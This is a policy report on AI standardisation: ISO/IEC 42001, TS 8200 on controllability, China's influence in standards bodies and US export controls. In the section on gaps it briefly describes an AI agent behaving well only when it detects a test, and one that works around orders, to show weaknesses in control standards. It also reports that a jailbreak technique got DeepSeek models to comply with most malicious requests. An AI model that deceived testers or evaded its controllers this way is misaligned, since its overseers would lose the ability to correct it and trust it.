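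The certificate is weak evidence of how safe a particular model is. One developer might test whether its model helps novices make weapons, while another tests only for offensive language. An auditor could probably certify both if each had assessed its risks and followed its own procedures.

ISO/IEC 23894 helps with the risk assessment. It applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI, according to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). An organisation identifies a risk, estimates how likely and how serious it is, compares the result with a limit the organisation has set itself, and decides what to do.

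TR 5469 deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists the three situations it covers:

- AI works inside a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a press when it sees a hand.
- A conventional device guards equipment that AI controls, such as a mechanical speed limiter on a robot.
- Engineers use AI to design a safety function, such as the software for a brake.

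The report sorts AI techniques into three classes, based on whether engineers can use existing methods to show that a technique is safe, need additional methods, or cannot show it at all. As a technical report, it cannot require anyone to avoid the last class. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on a proposal for a separate document with requirements.

### Who proposed the specification on controllability?

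Chinese experts led the work on TS 8200. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a ballot at its online plenary in April and May 2021, and ISO and IEC published the specification in April 2024. Its editor was Xiaoqi Cao of China, whom SC 42 re-appointed in October 2024. Someone named Cao Xiaoqi also contributed to CESI's 2021 white paper, which does not give contributors' employers.

The public record does not name the country that proposed the specification. BSI, the British national body, asked for comments on the proposal, and its notice of the same title gives the proposal's scope and reasons but not its proposer. China is the most likely proposer, because the proposing country nominates the project leader and the known editor is Chinese.

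If China did propose it, TS 8200 is a rare documented case of a participant getting its text adopted. The published scope is almost identical to the one in the BSI notice, down to an ungrammatical phrase about "enhancement for" controllability. Most of the proposal's reasoning also survives in the introduction, with some changes:

| Subject | 2021 proposal | 2024 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | An AI system takes wrong decisions without outside control | An AI system takes any decisions without outside control |
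| Handing over control | Should be easy, within reasonable limits | Ideally happens within reasonable limits |
| Cost of a handover | Stakeholders consider it | Stakeholders can consider it |
| Who benefits from safety | End users | Users and other people |

The committee broadened the reasons for wanting control but weakened the advice on handovers. This comparison covers only the opening pages. The detailed requirements came later, and the working group may have taken them from many countries.

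### How control works in TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines control as comparing what a system does with what it should do, and correcting any difference. An AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

To make a system observable, its designers divide its operation into states, such as "running normally" and "stopped". Each state should have a meaning for the system's task, last long enough to test, and be visible to qualified people, for example through logs. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A state whose safety is uncertain counts as unsafe.

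A controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a handover, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over. The handover does not itself change what the system is doing, but it can go wrong, for example if each controller believes the other is in charge. Under TS 8200, designers should reduce uncertainty about who is in control.

The new controller can then intervene to move the system into another state. Intervening takes time, energy and materials, and can have side effects. For example, a driver who takes over from an automated car too late may cause the crash that the handover was meant to prevent.

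TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but it does not require the controller to be human. A system that only another program could stop might therefore comply. China's Ethical Norms of 2021 are stricter, since they let people shut an AI system down at any time.

TS 8200 uses "control" only in the engineering sense, but the word has other meanings in this field. In ISO/IEC 23894 it refers to the measures an organisation uses to restrict a source of risk, so a company can have many "controls" and still be unable to stop its system. In Chinese policy, "controllability" (可控) can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference.

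### An example: a water treatment plant

Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant. It has four states: normal dosing, cautious dosing when its sensors disagree, a fixed dose, and stopped. The operator on duty is the controller. The control points are a dose setting on the operator's screen and a stop button.

An engineer begins by disconnecting a sensor. The system should switch to cautious dosing and show this on the screen. If the screen still shows "normal", the system fails the first condition, even if the dose is right.

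The AI system then releases the dose setting, the screen confirms that the operator has control of it, and the operator chooses the fixed dose. The engineer checks that the amount of chlorine entering the water has changed, not just the number on the screen. If the water would become unsafe after ten minutes and the whole handover takes two, there is enough time. The introduction to TS 8200 calls only for "reasonable" limits, so the plant has to work out its own figures.

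Finally, the engineer cuts the network cable. The AI system keeps dosing but no longer receives instructions. Under TS 8200 this is an "out of control state", even while the dose is still correct. The plant could solve the problem with a hand-operated valve that does not depend on the network.

The stop button also needs testing, because an off switch alone does not make a system controllable in a useful sense. Stopping the system prevents an overdose, but it could send untreated water to people's homes. If it would, stopping is unsafe, and the operator should use the fixed dose in an emergency.

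### What the documents leave out

The method suits the water plant because engineers can list its states and check the chlorine themselves. It is much harder to apply to a general AI agent that writes software, uses the internet and pursues a goal for days. Nobody can list all of that agent's states in advance, and the controller may depend on the agent's own reports of what it is doing.

The two conditions in TS 8200 do not address deception. An agent that behaved well whenever it detected a test could appear to satisfy both. The definition of an out-of-control state has a similar weakness, because it covers a system that *cannot* receive or execute instructions. The causes it lists are lost communication, "system defection" (probably a mistake for "defect"), limited resources and security problems. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention a system that understands an order and works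 around it.

The other three documents also set no threshold at which a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks should stop its release, and they do not specify how to test a frontier model for such abilities. A developer could add these tests to its 42001 procedures, but it can remain certified without them.

SC 42 specifies procedures rather than thresholds partly because it writes for hospitals, banks and factories as well as for a few frontier developers. A threshold in a 2023 standard might also have been out of date before the committee could revise it, and countries can agree on a procedure more easily than on an acceptable level of danger. But developers who follow only the procedure will each decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable.

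SC 42 has begun some work that could help. The closest project is the China-led specification on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC 25568. CESI's title for it is "guidance on addressing risks", which suggests that it will give advice rather than set limits. In October 2024, the committee also turned its work on testing into a series, with parts on testing AI systems in general and on verification and validation. Singapore's 2026 proposal on testing generative AI could bring this work closer to evaluating frontier models. SC 42 also agreed to launch a ballot in April 2023 on a project that gives guidance on human oversight.

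None of the project titles in the October 2024 resolutions or in CESI's 2025 list mentions dangerous capabilities or deception. CESI saw international standards moving from trustworthiness towards the quality of products and services. This could be useful if "quality" came to include safety tests of the model itself, since 42001 covers only the organisation.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

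Peter Cihon, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that existing standards bodies could spread AI rules internationally. These bodies already have ways to get experts from many countries to agree on a text and to distribute it. Other institutions can then press companies to comply. Customers can ask for certificates, governments can cite the standard in laws, and trade rules can discourage countries from writing conflicting standards. Cihon's examples included cybersecurity, where international standards had spread good practice to nearly 160 countries.

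Cihon also saw a weakness in this plan, because ISO's work on AI in 2019 was mainly about making markets efficient, and leading AI laboratories that worried about safety did not take part. A standard could therefore spread around the world without making AI much safer. China is a good test of the argument because it helps write the standards and can also enforce its own.

By July 2025, China's mirror committee had adopted two SC 42 standards, on terminology and on management systems, according to SESEC. The Chinese version of 42001, GB/T 45081-2024, is an identical adoption, which permits editorial changes but no technical ones. SESEC does not report whether the Chinese version of the terminology standard changed any definitions. Any such changes would matter for safety because TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from the international version.

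SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* shows that the group handling China's exchange with SC 42 also drafts national standards on both subjects, which is probably why those subjects came first. Chinese experts led the work on TS 8200, but it was not among the adopted standards. Canada has adopted it, according to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*.

CESI's report describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that companies can be certified against, but it names no Chinese developer that holds a certificate. If a company announced that it had one, readers would still need to check what it covers, because a certificate applies only to a stated part of the business. A certificate for a cloud service, for example, might not cover the team that trains the company's largest model.

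CESI compares 42001 with a domestic alternative, China's AI management capability maturity model, which grades companies from 1 to 5 instead of passing or failing them. The grade covers strategy, governance, resources, development, application, and security and trustworthiness. A company at level 1 manages AI only within individual projects, while one at level 5 can promote its own methods as best practice for its industry. Most of the model concerns how well a company uses AI, so a high grade is not necessarily evidence of safety.

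Large customers can make a voluntary test hard to avoid by using it in procurement. CESI uses its large-model benchmark, LMBench, to help state-owned enterprises choose suppliers. By July 2025 it had evaluated language models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and produced a general whitelist. It was also helping to select models for the oil company Sinopec and two state power grid companies.

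This is the channel Cihon described, but China uses it for a domestic benchmark. The security part of LMBench covers legal compliance, "value alignment" and privacy. CESI lists no test of whether a model helps with weapons or resists human control. If CESI added one, Chinese developers would have a strong commercial reason to pass it.

Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate, for example for protecting national security. The agreement therefore puts only light pressure on China to use SC 42's standards.

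Companies that export have a more direct reason to follow international standards, whatever Chinese law requires. In April 2026 CESI met with companies including Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and Ant Group, and commerce ministry officials attended. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), the participants concluded that standards are critical for access to foreign markets and compliance there.

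However, a 42001 certificate may not be enough for the European market. European committees are writing separate standards to support the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. A company that follows the officially recognised ones is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

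In China, a standard labelled GB is mandatory, GB/T is recommended, and GB/Z is only guidance. But SESEC warned foreign companies in 2026 that guidance documents increasingly lead to formal national standards and may later affect market access. That year, China's standards agency gave unusual publicity to two such documents, on grading the intelligence of consumer devices and on connecting AI agents.

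A recommended standard can also matter as soon as it is published. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Developers use it to prepare the security assessment required to register a public model. By June 2025, developers had registered 401 models. No SC 42 document has a comparable role in Chinese regulation.

Cihon's argument therefore applies better to the spread of standards than to their enforcement. China adopted an international management standard without changes, but the state gives most of its support to domestic texts.

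### The safety standards China writes for itself

CESI's 2025 report lists 21 published or planned Chinese national standards on AI safety and governance. Fourteen have titles that begin with "cybersecurity technology", the field of the committee TC260. Only three of the 21 had been issued by then, all among those fourteen. They cover the security of generative AI services, data labelling and training data.

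Some of the planned standards are closer to what the Asilomar principles mean by AI safety, including guidelines for building guardrails, security requirements for agents and robots, and a method for grading AI applications by risk. A separate list of standards on large models includes one for evaluating alignment. The titles do not show whether "alignment" means obeying a user's intentions, following Chinese law, or both.

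TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) describes more fully what Chinese standards writers regard as dangerous. It divides risks into those inside the technology, such as faulty data or models that nobody can explain, and those that arise from its use. The second group includes misuse for weapons and the possibility of humans losing control of AI in the future. The framework suggests technical and organisational measures for each risk.

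The committee published version 2.0 in September 2025. The new version added a principle on preventing loss of control and a category for wider effects on society and the environment. It also proposed five grades of risk, which depend on where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people it affects.

The framework covers more of the gaps than SC 42's four documents, since it explicitly names weapons and loss of control. But it is also voluntary, and its grades are not based on a measured threshold, so two testers could agree that a model knows a lot about biology and disagree about whether it is a "major" risk. TC260 can turn parts of the framework into national standards, which regulators could then use. The planned standard on grading AI applications might be one way to do so.

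### The commitments of 17 Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments through the AIIA, the industry alliance that drafted the 2019 pledge. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study the safety of frontier systems.

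Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that these promises closely follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Singer interprets the resemblance as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging.

In Seoul, companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The main difference is that the Chinese commitments include no equivalent promise to stop, so they are easier to keep and it is harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken them.

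Zhipu had signed both sets of commitments but did not publish a framework by the Seoul deadline. Some companies outside China also missed the deadline. Zhipu's case is the clearest evidence that a Chinese signer broke a promise, because the Seoul signers agreed to publish a document by a set date.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index provides less direct evidence. In July 2025 it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F, while the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, received a C+. Both Chinese companies rose to the D range that December. The index depends heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so it may miss safety work that a Chinese company reports only to regulators. But the 17 companies had promised openness, so a low score is a fair criticism on that point.

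DeepSeek did become somewhat more open. In September 2025 it released safety test results for its R1 model with a paper in *Nature*. Later that month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

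The centre belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a competitor, so a neutral laboratory should repeat the test, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The gap does not prove that DeepSeek broke its promise to test its models, because a company can find a weakness and release the model anyway. Neither the AIIA commitments nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a pass mark that would have prevented such a release.

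## Does the Chinese state steer its participants, and does it change the results?

The Chinese state steers its participants in international standards work by setting aims, paying for proposals and, in ISO and IEC, casting the national vote. There is far less evidence that this steering changes the published texts. Critics usually cite cases from telecommunications bodies, and nobody has publicly shown that state pressure altered a safety requirement in SC 42 or the IEEE.

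### What China wants from international standards

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan's goals were for China to have a first set of AI standards by 2020 and to lead in a range of AI fields by 2030. In DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks counted 24 uses of the word "standards" in the plan, almost as many as the 26 uses of "policy".

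CESI followed in January 2018 with a white paper on AI standardisation, prepared with more than 30 companies, universities and other organisations. *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (Ding, 2018) contains parts of it in English.

One target of China's October 2021 national standards strategy, which covers all industries, was for 85% of Chinese standards to align with international ones. China could raise that share either by adopting foreign standards or by getting its own adopted abroad, and *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, found it unclear which China intended.

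"China Standards 2035" was a research project that SAC launched in 2018, though Western commentators often cite it as a master plan. According to *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), the project's recommendations led to intense infighting in the bureaucracy, and the government never fully adopted them.

*Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, is the broadest survey of Chinese policy on AI standards. They started with five documents from a legal database and followed references to reach a total of 38. Nineteen of these aim to take Chinese standards abroad, and 18 aim to give companies and markets a larger role in setting standards. Eleven propose using the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. Zhu and colleagues take the phrase "firm-led and state-guided"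 from the documents. Because the survey covers only officials' stated aims, it doesn't show how delegates act in meetings.

### Why China wants it

One motive is money, because the owner of a patented technology can collect royalties from everyone who builds to a standard that requires it. Ding, Triolo and Sacks quote a popular Chinese saying that ranks companies that set standards first, those that develop technology second, and those that only make products last. Patent income matters a great deal in mobile telephony, but it is probably a weak motive for SC 42's safety documents, because a company can write a risk policy without using patented technology.

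Prestige also matters. Chinese officials talk about a "right to speak", meaning a say in writing the rules, and regret that China had little part in setting the early internet's rules.

The white paper gives public trust more weight than critics tend to acknowledge. It argues that AI can develop only if people trust that its benefits far outweigh its harms. It calls for standard tests for products such as facial recognition systems and service robots, and warns that government departments could do harm by misusing personal data. Trust also serves a political aim, since the 2017 plan treats social stability as a goal of AI policy.

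Finally, China wants a leading role on safety and ethics. The white paper noted that people from many countries may work on the same AI technology without shared rules, and concluded that China should promote universal principles and standards. An official Chinese account of SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing, described standards as a way to lead international governance of AI safety and ethics.

These motives can conflict. A strict safety test would help build trust, but a company hoping to sell its products abroad would prefer a test they already pass.

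### The worry about civil society

Ding, Triolo and Sacks warned in 2018 that Chinese success in SC 42 could tilt AI policy towards "government-driven technical organizations" and weaken the voices of independent civil society. In North America and Europe, rights groups and consumer organisations publicly debate questions such as algorithmic bias, but they have little presence on the standards committees that could settle those questions first. China's delegation would be unlikely to include such groups, because a state institute organises it.

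China could influence the results without breaking any rules. *Standardisation in practice*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes a strategy of leading committees, hosting meetings and arriving early with complete technical proposals, all within the formal procedures. Sheehan and Feldgoise, who think most American fears are exaggerated, agree that the people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final text. They add that state money gives Chinese companies a head start.

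The effect of state steering on a safety standard could be hard to see. For example, a draft on transparency might require developers to explain their systems to the regulator but not to the people the systems affect. An engineer might find nothing wrong with it, but it would suit a government that puts political stability above individual rights, as MERICS says China's does. MERICS also points out that some Chinese companies active in AI ethics sell facial recognition to the police. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that Beijing was going beyond exporting technical standards and trying more broadly to rewrite global AI norms in line with its "authoritarian interests".

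The argument is weakest in its comparison with Western delegations, where companies also provide many of the experts and civil society is also scarce. Chinese influence could worsen that scarcity but did not cause it. The United States Studies Centre recommends that Western governments look for ways to bring in more people from civil society and academia.

### The cases that critics cite

| Case | Where it happened | Is it about AI? |
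|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies propose facial recognition standards | ITU | Yes |
| Chinese authorities pay for each proposal | Several bodies, with most complaints about the ITU | Not specifically |
| Lenovo faces anger over its votes on 5G | 3GPP | No |
| Chinese delegates receive orders to back Huawei | Two telecoms meetings | No |

The facial recognition case is the only one mainly about AI. Chinese companies including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua proposed standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, around 2019. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) uses one of these proposals as a case study. Unlike SC 42, the ITU has governments as its members, and China's industry ministry represents the country there, as Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* notes.

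The subsidies are well documented. Fuchs's *Cooperation and contestation* lists both state payments and numerical targets for submitting proposals. Paying per proposal rewards quantity, and ITU participants complain of dozens of poor ones. The United States Studies Centre cites a dataset in which Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to ITU standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% by 2021. Some American companies left ITU groups as a result. The subsidies therefore damaged the ITU's reputation, but the number of weak proposals doesn't show that they influenced the standards companies use.

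The Lenovo case took place in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards. In 2016, when its members were choosing coding methods for 5G, Lenovo first supported a method that the American company Qualcomm favoured over Huawei's, then backed Huawei's in a later round. When the votes became widely known in China in 2018, internet users called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its leaders publicly defended the company. The pressure came from the public after the votes rather than from a government order beforehand. It could still affect later votes, because other Chinese companies saw what happened to Lenovo.

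A 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, which Sheehan and Feldgoise cite, provides stronger evidence of direct pressure. According to the report, Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings learned that they had to vote for Huawei's proposal, which would clearly break the rules. ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, describes a broader accusation that Chinese delegates vote as a bloc because they expect punishment if they refuse.

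### How common is manipulation?

Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for evidence of undue Chinese influence from people who attend standards meetings. They read 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had made to a US government inquiry in 2021. One described a case of undue influence, and two others said the problem existed but gave no example. American standards professionals told them privately that manipulation was the exception, that some Chinese proposals were good, and that the weak ones failed quickly.

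The sample is small, and its members had reasons to keep quiet. A company might fear losing business in China, or fear that Washington would overreact. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge both problems and call their conclusion tentative.

Other studies of the period had similar findings. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) combined expert interviews with data on the membership of standards bodies, and found no current cause for concern about unfair Chinese influence. According to the United States Studies Centre, a 2022 survey of American industry for the US government reached a similar result for ISO and IEC, but found Chinese state influence more pronounced in the ITU. All this work predates SC 42's specification on controllability, and much of it relies on American participants. It would be useful to ask delegates from countries that depend more on Chinese investment.

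In a doctoral thesis on 3GPP and two internet bodies, Nanni studied the Chinese side through interviews, documents and network analysis, and concluded that the Chinese government does not fully control the country's private companies there. Companies and officials might also disagree on AI. Zhu and colleagues write that developers of generative AI generally do not share the authorities' interest in social stability, which makes it hard to agree on standards for moderating content.

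### Do posts and proposals bring influence?

The United States Studies Centre used annual reports and archived web pages to count the secretariats and convenorships that each country held in ISO. China's total rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of the posts, while China held about 11.5% and the rest of the world 4.5%. China had fewer posts than expected from its patents and scientific papers, whereas several European countries had more. This comparison is imperfect because Chinese subsidies may also have inflated the number of patents.

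In *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, Baron and Kanevskaia compared attendance with leadership in 3GPP, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the IETF, which writes internet standards. In all three, people from China made up a smaller share of working group chairs than of attendees. But Huawei, which sent more people to each body than any other company, had a larger share of chairs than of attendees, as did other large companies. It had also recruited many people with experience of standards meetings, and experience was the best predictor of who would become a chair. China's share of leadership may therefore grow without any pressure from the state.

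Studies of accepted proposals come closer to measuring influence on a text. Schott and Schaefer (2023), in *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization*, used logistic regression to estimate how factors such as a company's origin and experience changed the odds that 3GPP would accept its contributions. Contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established companies in industrialised economies. Schott and colleagues later found that Chinese firms narrowed the gap after the move from 3G to 4G, when they strengthened their ties with other companies, especially in the Asia-Pacific.

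Newer figures show no such gap for Huawei. *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024), by the market research firm ABI Research, credits it with 95,411 contributions between 2016 and June 2024, 39% of which were approved. Ericsson and Nokia each had 37% approved. Both findings can be true, since Huawei is far more experienced than most Chinese companies.

Even approval is an imperfect measure, because an approved contribution might be anything from the central idea of a standard to a corrected comma. Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership* (2022) argues that 3GPP gradually refines shared ideas rather than simply accepting or rejecting each contribution. Qualcomm competes with Huawei and has an interest in playing down Huawei's totals, but its description of the process is plausible.

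### Do consensus rules filter out political proposals?

Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that anyone who wants to force through a bad standard has to get other experts to accept it and then get companies to use it. Most international standards are voluntary, so an industry can ignore one it dislikes, as many companies do with ITU standards.

The first obstacle works best against crude proposals, because experts will notice if a draft favours one company's product or is technically poor. Ding, Triolo and Sacks feared a competent draft with a political consequence that nobody in the room objects to. Experts are less likely to stop such a draft, so consensus protects civil society only if somebody present speaks for it.

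The second obstacle is weaker inside China, where the state can make a standard compulsory. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that China could get the ITU to approve one of its own standards, then impose it at home as an "international" one, which would disadvantage foreign companies. But China's power over its own market has limits. In 2003 it planned to require a Chinese security protocol in all wireless devices sold in the country. It backed down after other countries objected, although government departments still have to use the protocol, according to Zhu and colleagues.

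*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben‐Seip, 2023) found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Von Ingersleben‐Seip calls the analysis preliminary. Safety standards raise both technical and ethical questions, such as how to test whether a system stops on command and who may stop it.

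### Other countries have interests too

Western companies also send people to standards meetings to protect their products. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm hold many posts in 3GPP, and Cisco leads in the IETF. The United States Studies Centre points out that a multinational can employ experts in several national delegations at once, which could give it more influence than some countries have. Nationality can also be a poor guide to a participant's interests, as with SC 42's chair, a US nominee who works for a Huawei subsidiary.

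Western governments have political aims as well. The US standards strategy of 2023 calls for standards that "reflect our values", and Australia's government uses similar words. A policy brief on PubAffairs Bruxelles describes both China and the EU as using AI standards to reduce risks and pursue broad political goals. Wanting to shape a standard is therefore normal. China differs mainly in how closely the state is involved, through subsidies and the agency that casts the vote, and in how little room its citizens have to challenge the government's position.

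### Can anyone show Chinese influence on safety in SC 42?

China has one vote in SC 42 and cannot control the committee through voting. If all 49 participating members voted on a draft international standard and no other country did, China would need 12 partners to block it and 36 to pass it. Blocking was easier in December 2020, when ISO listed 31 participating members and China would have needed seven partners.

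China supplies about 13% of SC 42's registered experts, but on the latest full lists it had only about 7% of the convenor posts and 7% of the renewed editorships, a pattern like the one Baron and Kanevskaia found elsewhere. If a Chinese expert has since taken over the data group, as CESI reported, China's share of convenors has risen to 13%, in line with its share of experts.

Few of these posts concern safety. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set up a joint group to write a framework for schemes that certify AI systems, and named a Swiss co-convenor. The framework could affect how strictly auditors check AI systems, so the co-convenor's post may matter more for safety than several posts on computing methods.

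TS 8200, the specification on controllability, is the most likely example of Chinese influence on safety. It had a Chinese editor, China probably proposed it, and much of the proposal's opening text survived. Its subject also fits Chinese policy, since the 2017 plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. The state's priorities may therefore have helped put controllability on SC 42's agenda.

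The state's influence on the content is much harder to find. TS 8200, which covers how to take control of a failing machine, gives governments no special role, and engineers anywhere might have proposed it. It also needed a two-thirds majority, so many other countries found it acceptable.

A clearer sign would be a rule that makes sense only in China's political system. China's domestic standard for generative AI services has such a rule, which requires training data and output to respect "socialist core values". Zhu and colleagues doubt that China has the will or the ability to take that standard abroad, and no Chinese-led SC 42 project has a title that suggests an attempt. They also found that China has relatively few standards on the basic safety of AI itself, so it has less to export on this subject than its total number of standards implies.

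Subtler influence could still have gone unnoticed, because outsiders cannot see who asked for each change. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies publish more about votes, proposals and contributions. For SC 42, the national comments on TS 8200 and on the unfinished specification for generative AI risks would be the most useful to publish first.

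## How have sanctions and export controls limited joint work?

US law has rarely banned Chinese participants from international AI work, but uncertainty about the law has limited joint work. In 2019 and again in 2026, an American organisation excluded researchers because of their employers, then backed down within two weeks when it found it had gone further than the law required. In standards work, the uncertainty lasted for years, and American companies participated less because of it.

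### How a conversation can count as an export

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. From then on, anyone sending them goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules needed a licence. For Huawei this included EAR99 items, which are ordinary technology not on the department's control list.

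Published information is exempt from export controls, but much of what people say in standards meetings is unpublished. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* explains that engineers may first discuss a problem in settings that are not fully public, and that some of what they share never reaches the final text.

Under the export rules of 2019, an American engineer with a new way to test whether an AI system stops on command might have needed a licence to explain it at a closed meeting attended by a Huawei engineer, because the explanation could have counted as an export. She would not have needed one if she had posted the same explanation on a public website the day before.

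Holding the meeting abroad would not have avoided the restrictions. The IEEE, a New York corporation, considered itself bound by them in all its activities. IEEE (2019) warned its members that a transfer can take place in any country, even through an email or a conversation. Violations can lead to large fines or prison.

### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

The IEEE issued its first guidance on 22 May, six days after the listing, and replaced it on 2 June. The two statements gave Huawei's staff different rights:

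| Activity | 22 May 2019 | 2 June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting papers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reviewing or editing other people's papers | Only after acceptance | Allowed |
| Speaking at conferences open to the public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Joining closed technical discussions | Not allowed | No ban stated |
| Voting in leadership meetings | Allowed on non-technical business | Allowed on non-technical business |
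| Using technical mailing lists | Only with a public archive | Only if open or publicly archived |
| Taking part in standards groups | Left to a separate statement | Not mentioned |

The rule in the second row, which let Huawei's staff see papers only after acceptance, caused the anger. Reviewers help an editor decide whether to accept a paper, so in practice the rule excluded Huawei's staff from peer review.

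Tang Ziyi's *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation* (2019) reports that the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, cut ties with an IEEE division. Ten other societies, including the Chinese Institute of Electronics, sent a joint letter urging the IEEE to correct its mistake. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) dates the letter to Sunday 2 June, the same day as the IEEE's statement reversing its restrictions, so the letter probably came too late to change the outcome. Earlier protests may have mattered more, but the IEEE attributed the change to the Commerce Department's clarification that export controls did not apply to its publishing.

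The IEEE announced that all members could again take part in all its activities, regardless of employer. In its detailed guidance, however, it still restricted technical mailing lists and told members to ask their own lawyers about private conversations with Huawei's staff.

BIS had issued a temporary licence that let American companies work with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks, but it did not cover AI, so an IEEE group on AI had to rely on the exemption for public information. The restrictions did not permanently exclude Huawei, whose staff later joined the IEEE 2941 group.

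### Why American companies stayed away

The export rules put the legal risk on the person sharing the technology. A Huawei engineer could attend a meeting and listen, but an American who answered a question might break the law. Participants also had trouble knowing who was listening, because standards bodies often do not require people to name their employer.

In August 2019 BIS withdrew the permission for 5G standards and published an advisory opinion with examples of what the ban covered. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the opinion left companies unsure about preparatory work and technical exchanges not intended for publication. Some American participants limited their participation as a result.

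BIS then relaxed the rules in three steps:

| Date | Whose presence the permission covered | What participants could share without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Information needed for 5G standards |
| August 2019 | Nobody | Only information that was already exempt |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its affiliates | Low-level technology and software, for any standard in a recognised body |
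| September 2022 | Most organisations on the Entity List | Similar items, plus some encryption technology |
| July 2024 | Any organisation on the Entity List | The same items, including for work on published standards |

"Low-level" here means EAR99 items and those that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The June 2020 rule let American companies again share information that they had been free to share with Huawei before its listing, but only for standards work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* presents the rule as a way to protect American leadership, including in AI, rather than as a concession to Huawei.

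ANSI pointed out in *New Rule from Commerce Department Enables U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* (2020) that the new rule applied only to Huawei, not to other companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department had added the AI company SenseTime to that list in October 2019, so an American engineer could speak more freely in front of Huawei, the original target, than in front of SenseTime.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) reports that American companies then stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because other listed organisations were present, and that the bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The 2022 revision helped, but it did not cover organisations listed under certain other provisions, and BIS had added more than 400 of these since June 2020. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting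 that a listed party might attend.

BIS does not say how many companies withdrew or how many meetings moved, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its account is still good evidence of a real problem, because the agency was describing harm done by its own controls. The industry comments it received are less neutral, since companies generally want fewer restrictions.

### The rule in force in 2026

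Since July 2024, information that meets the conditions of the standards exemption has been outside the export rules altogether, whoever is in the room. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity* contains the text, which BIS last amended in October 2024. There are three conditions:

- The person releases the technology or software for a standards-related activity. This includes writing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, as well as checking that products conform to it.
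- The technology is low-level or belongs to one of a few permitted groups, mainly encryption and some satellite technology.
- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

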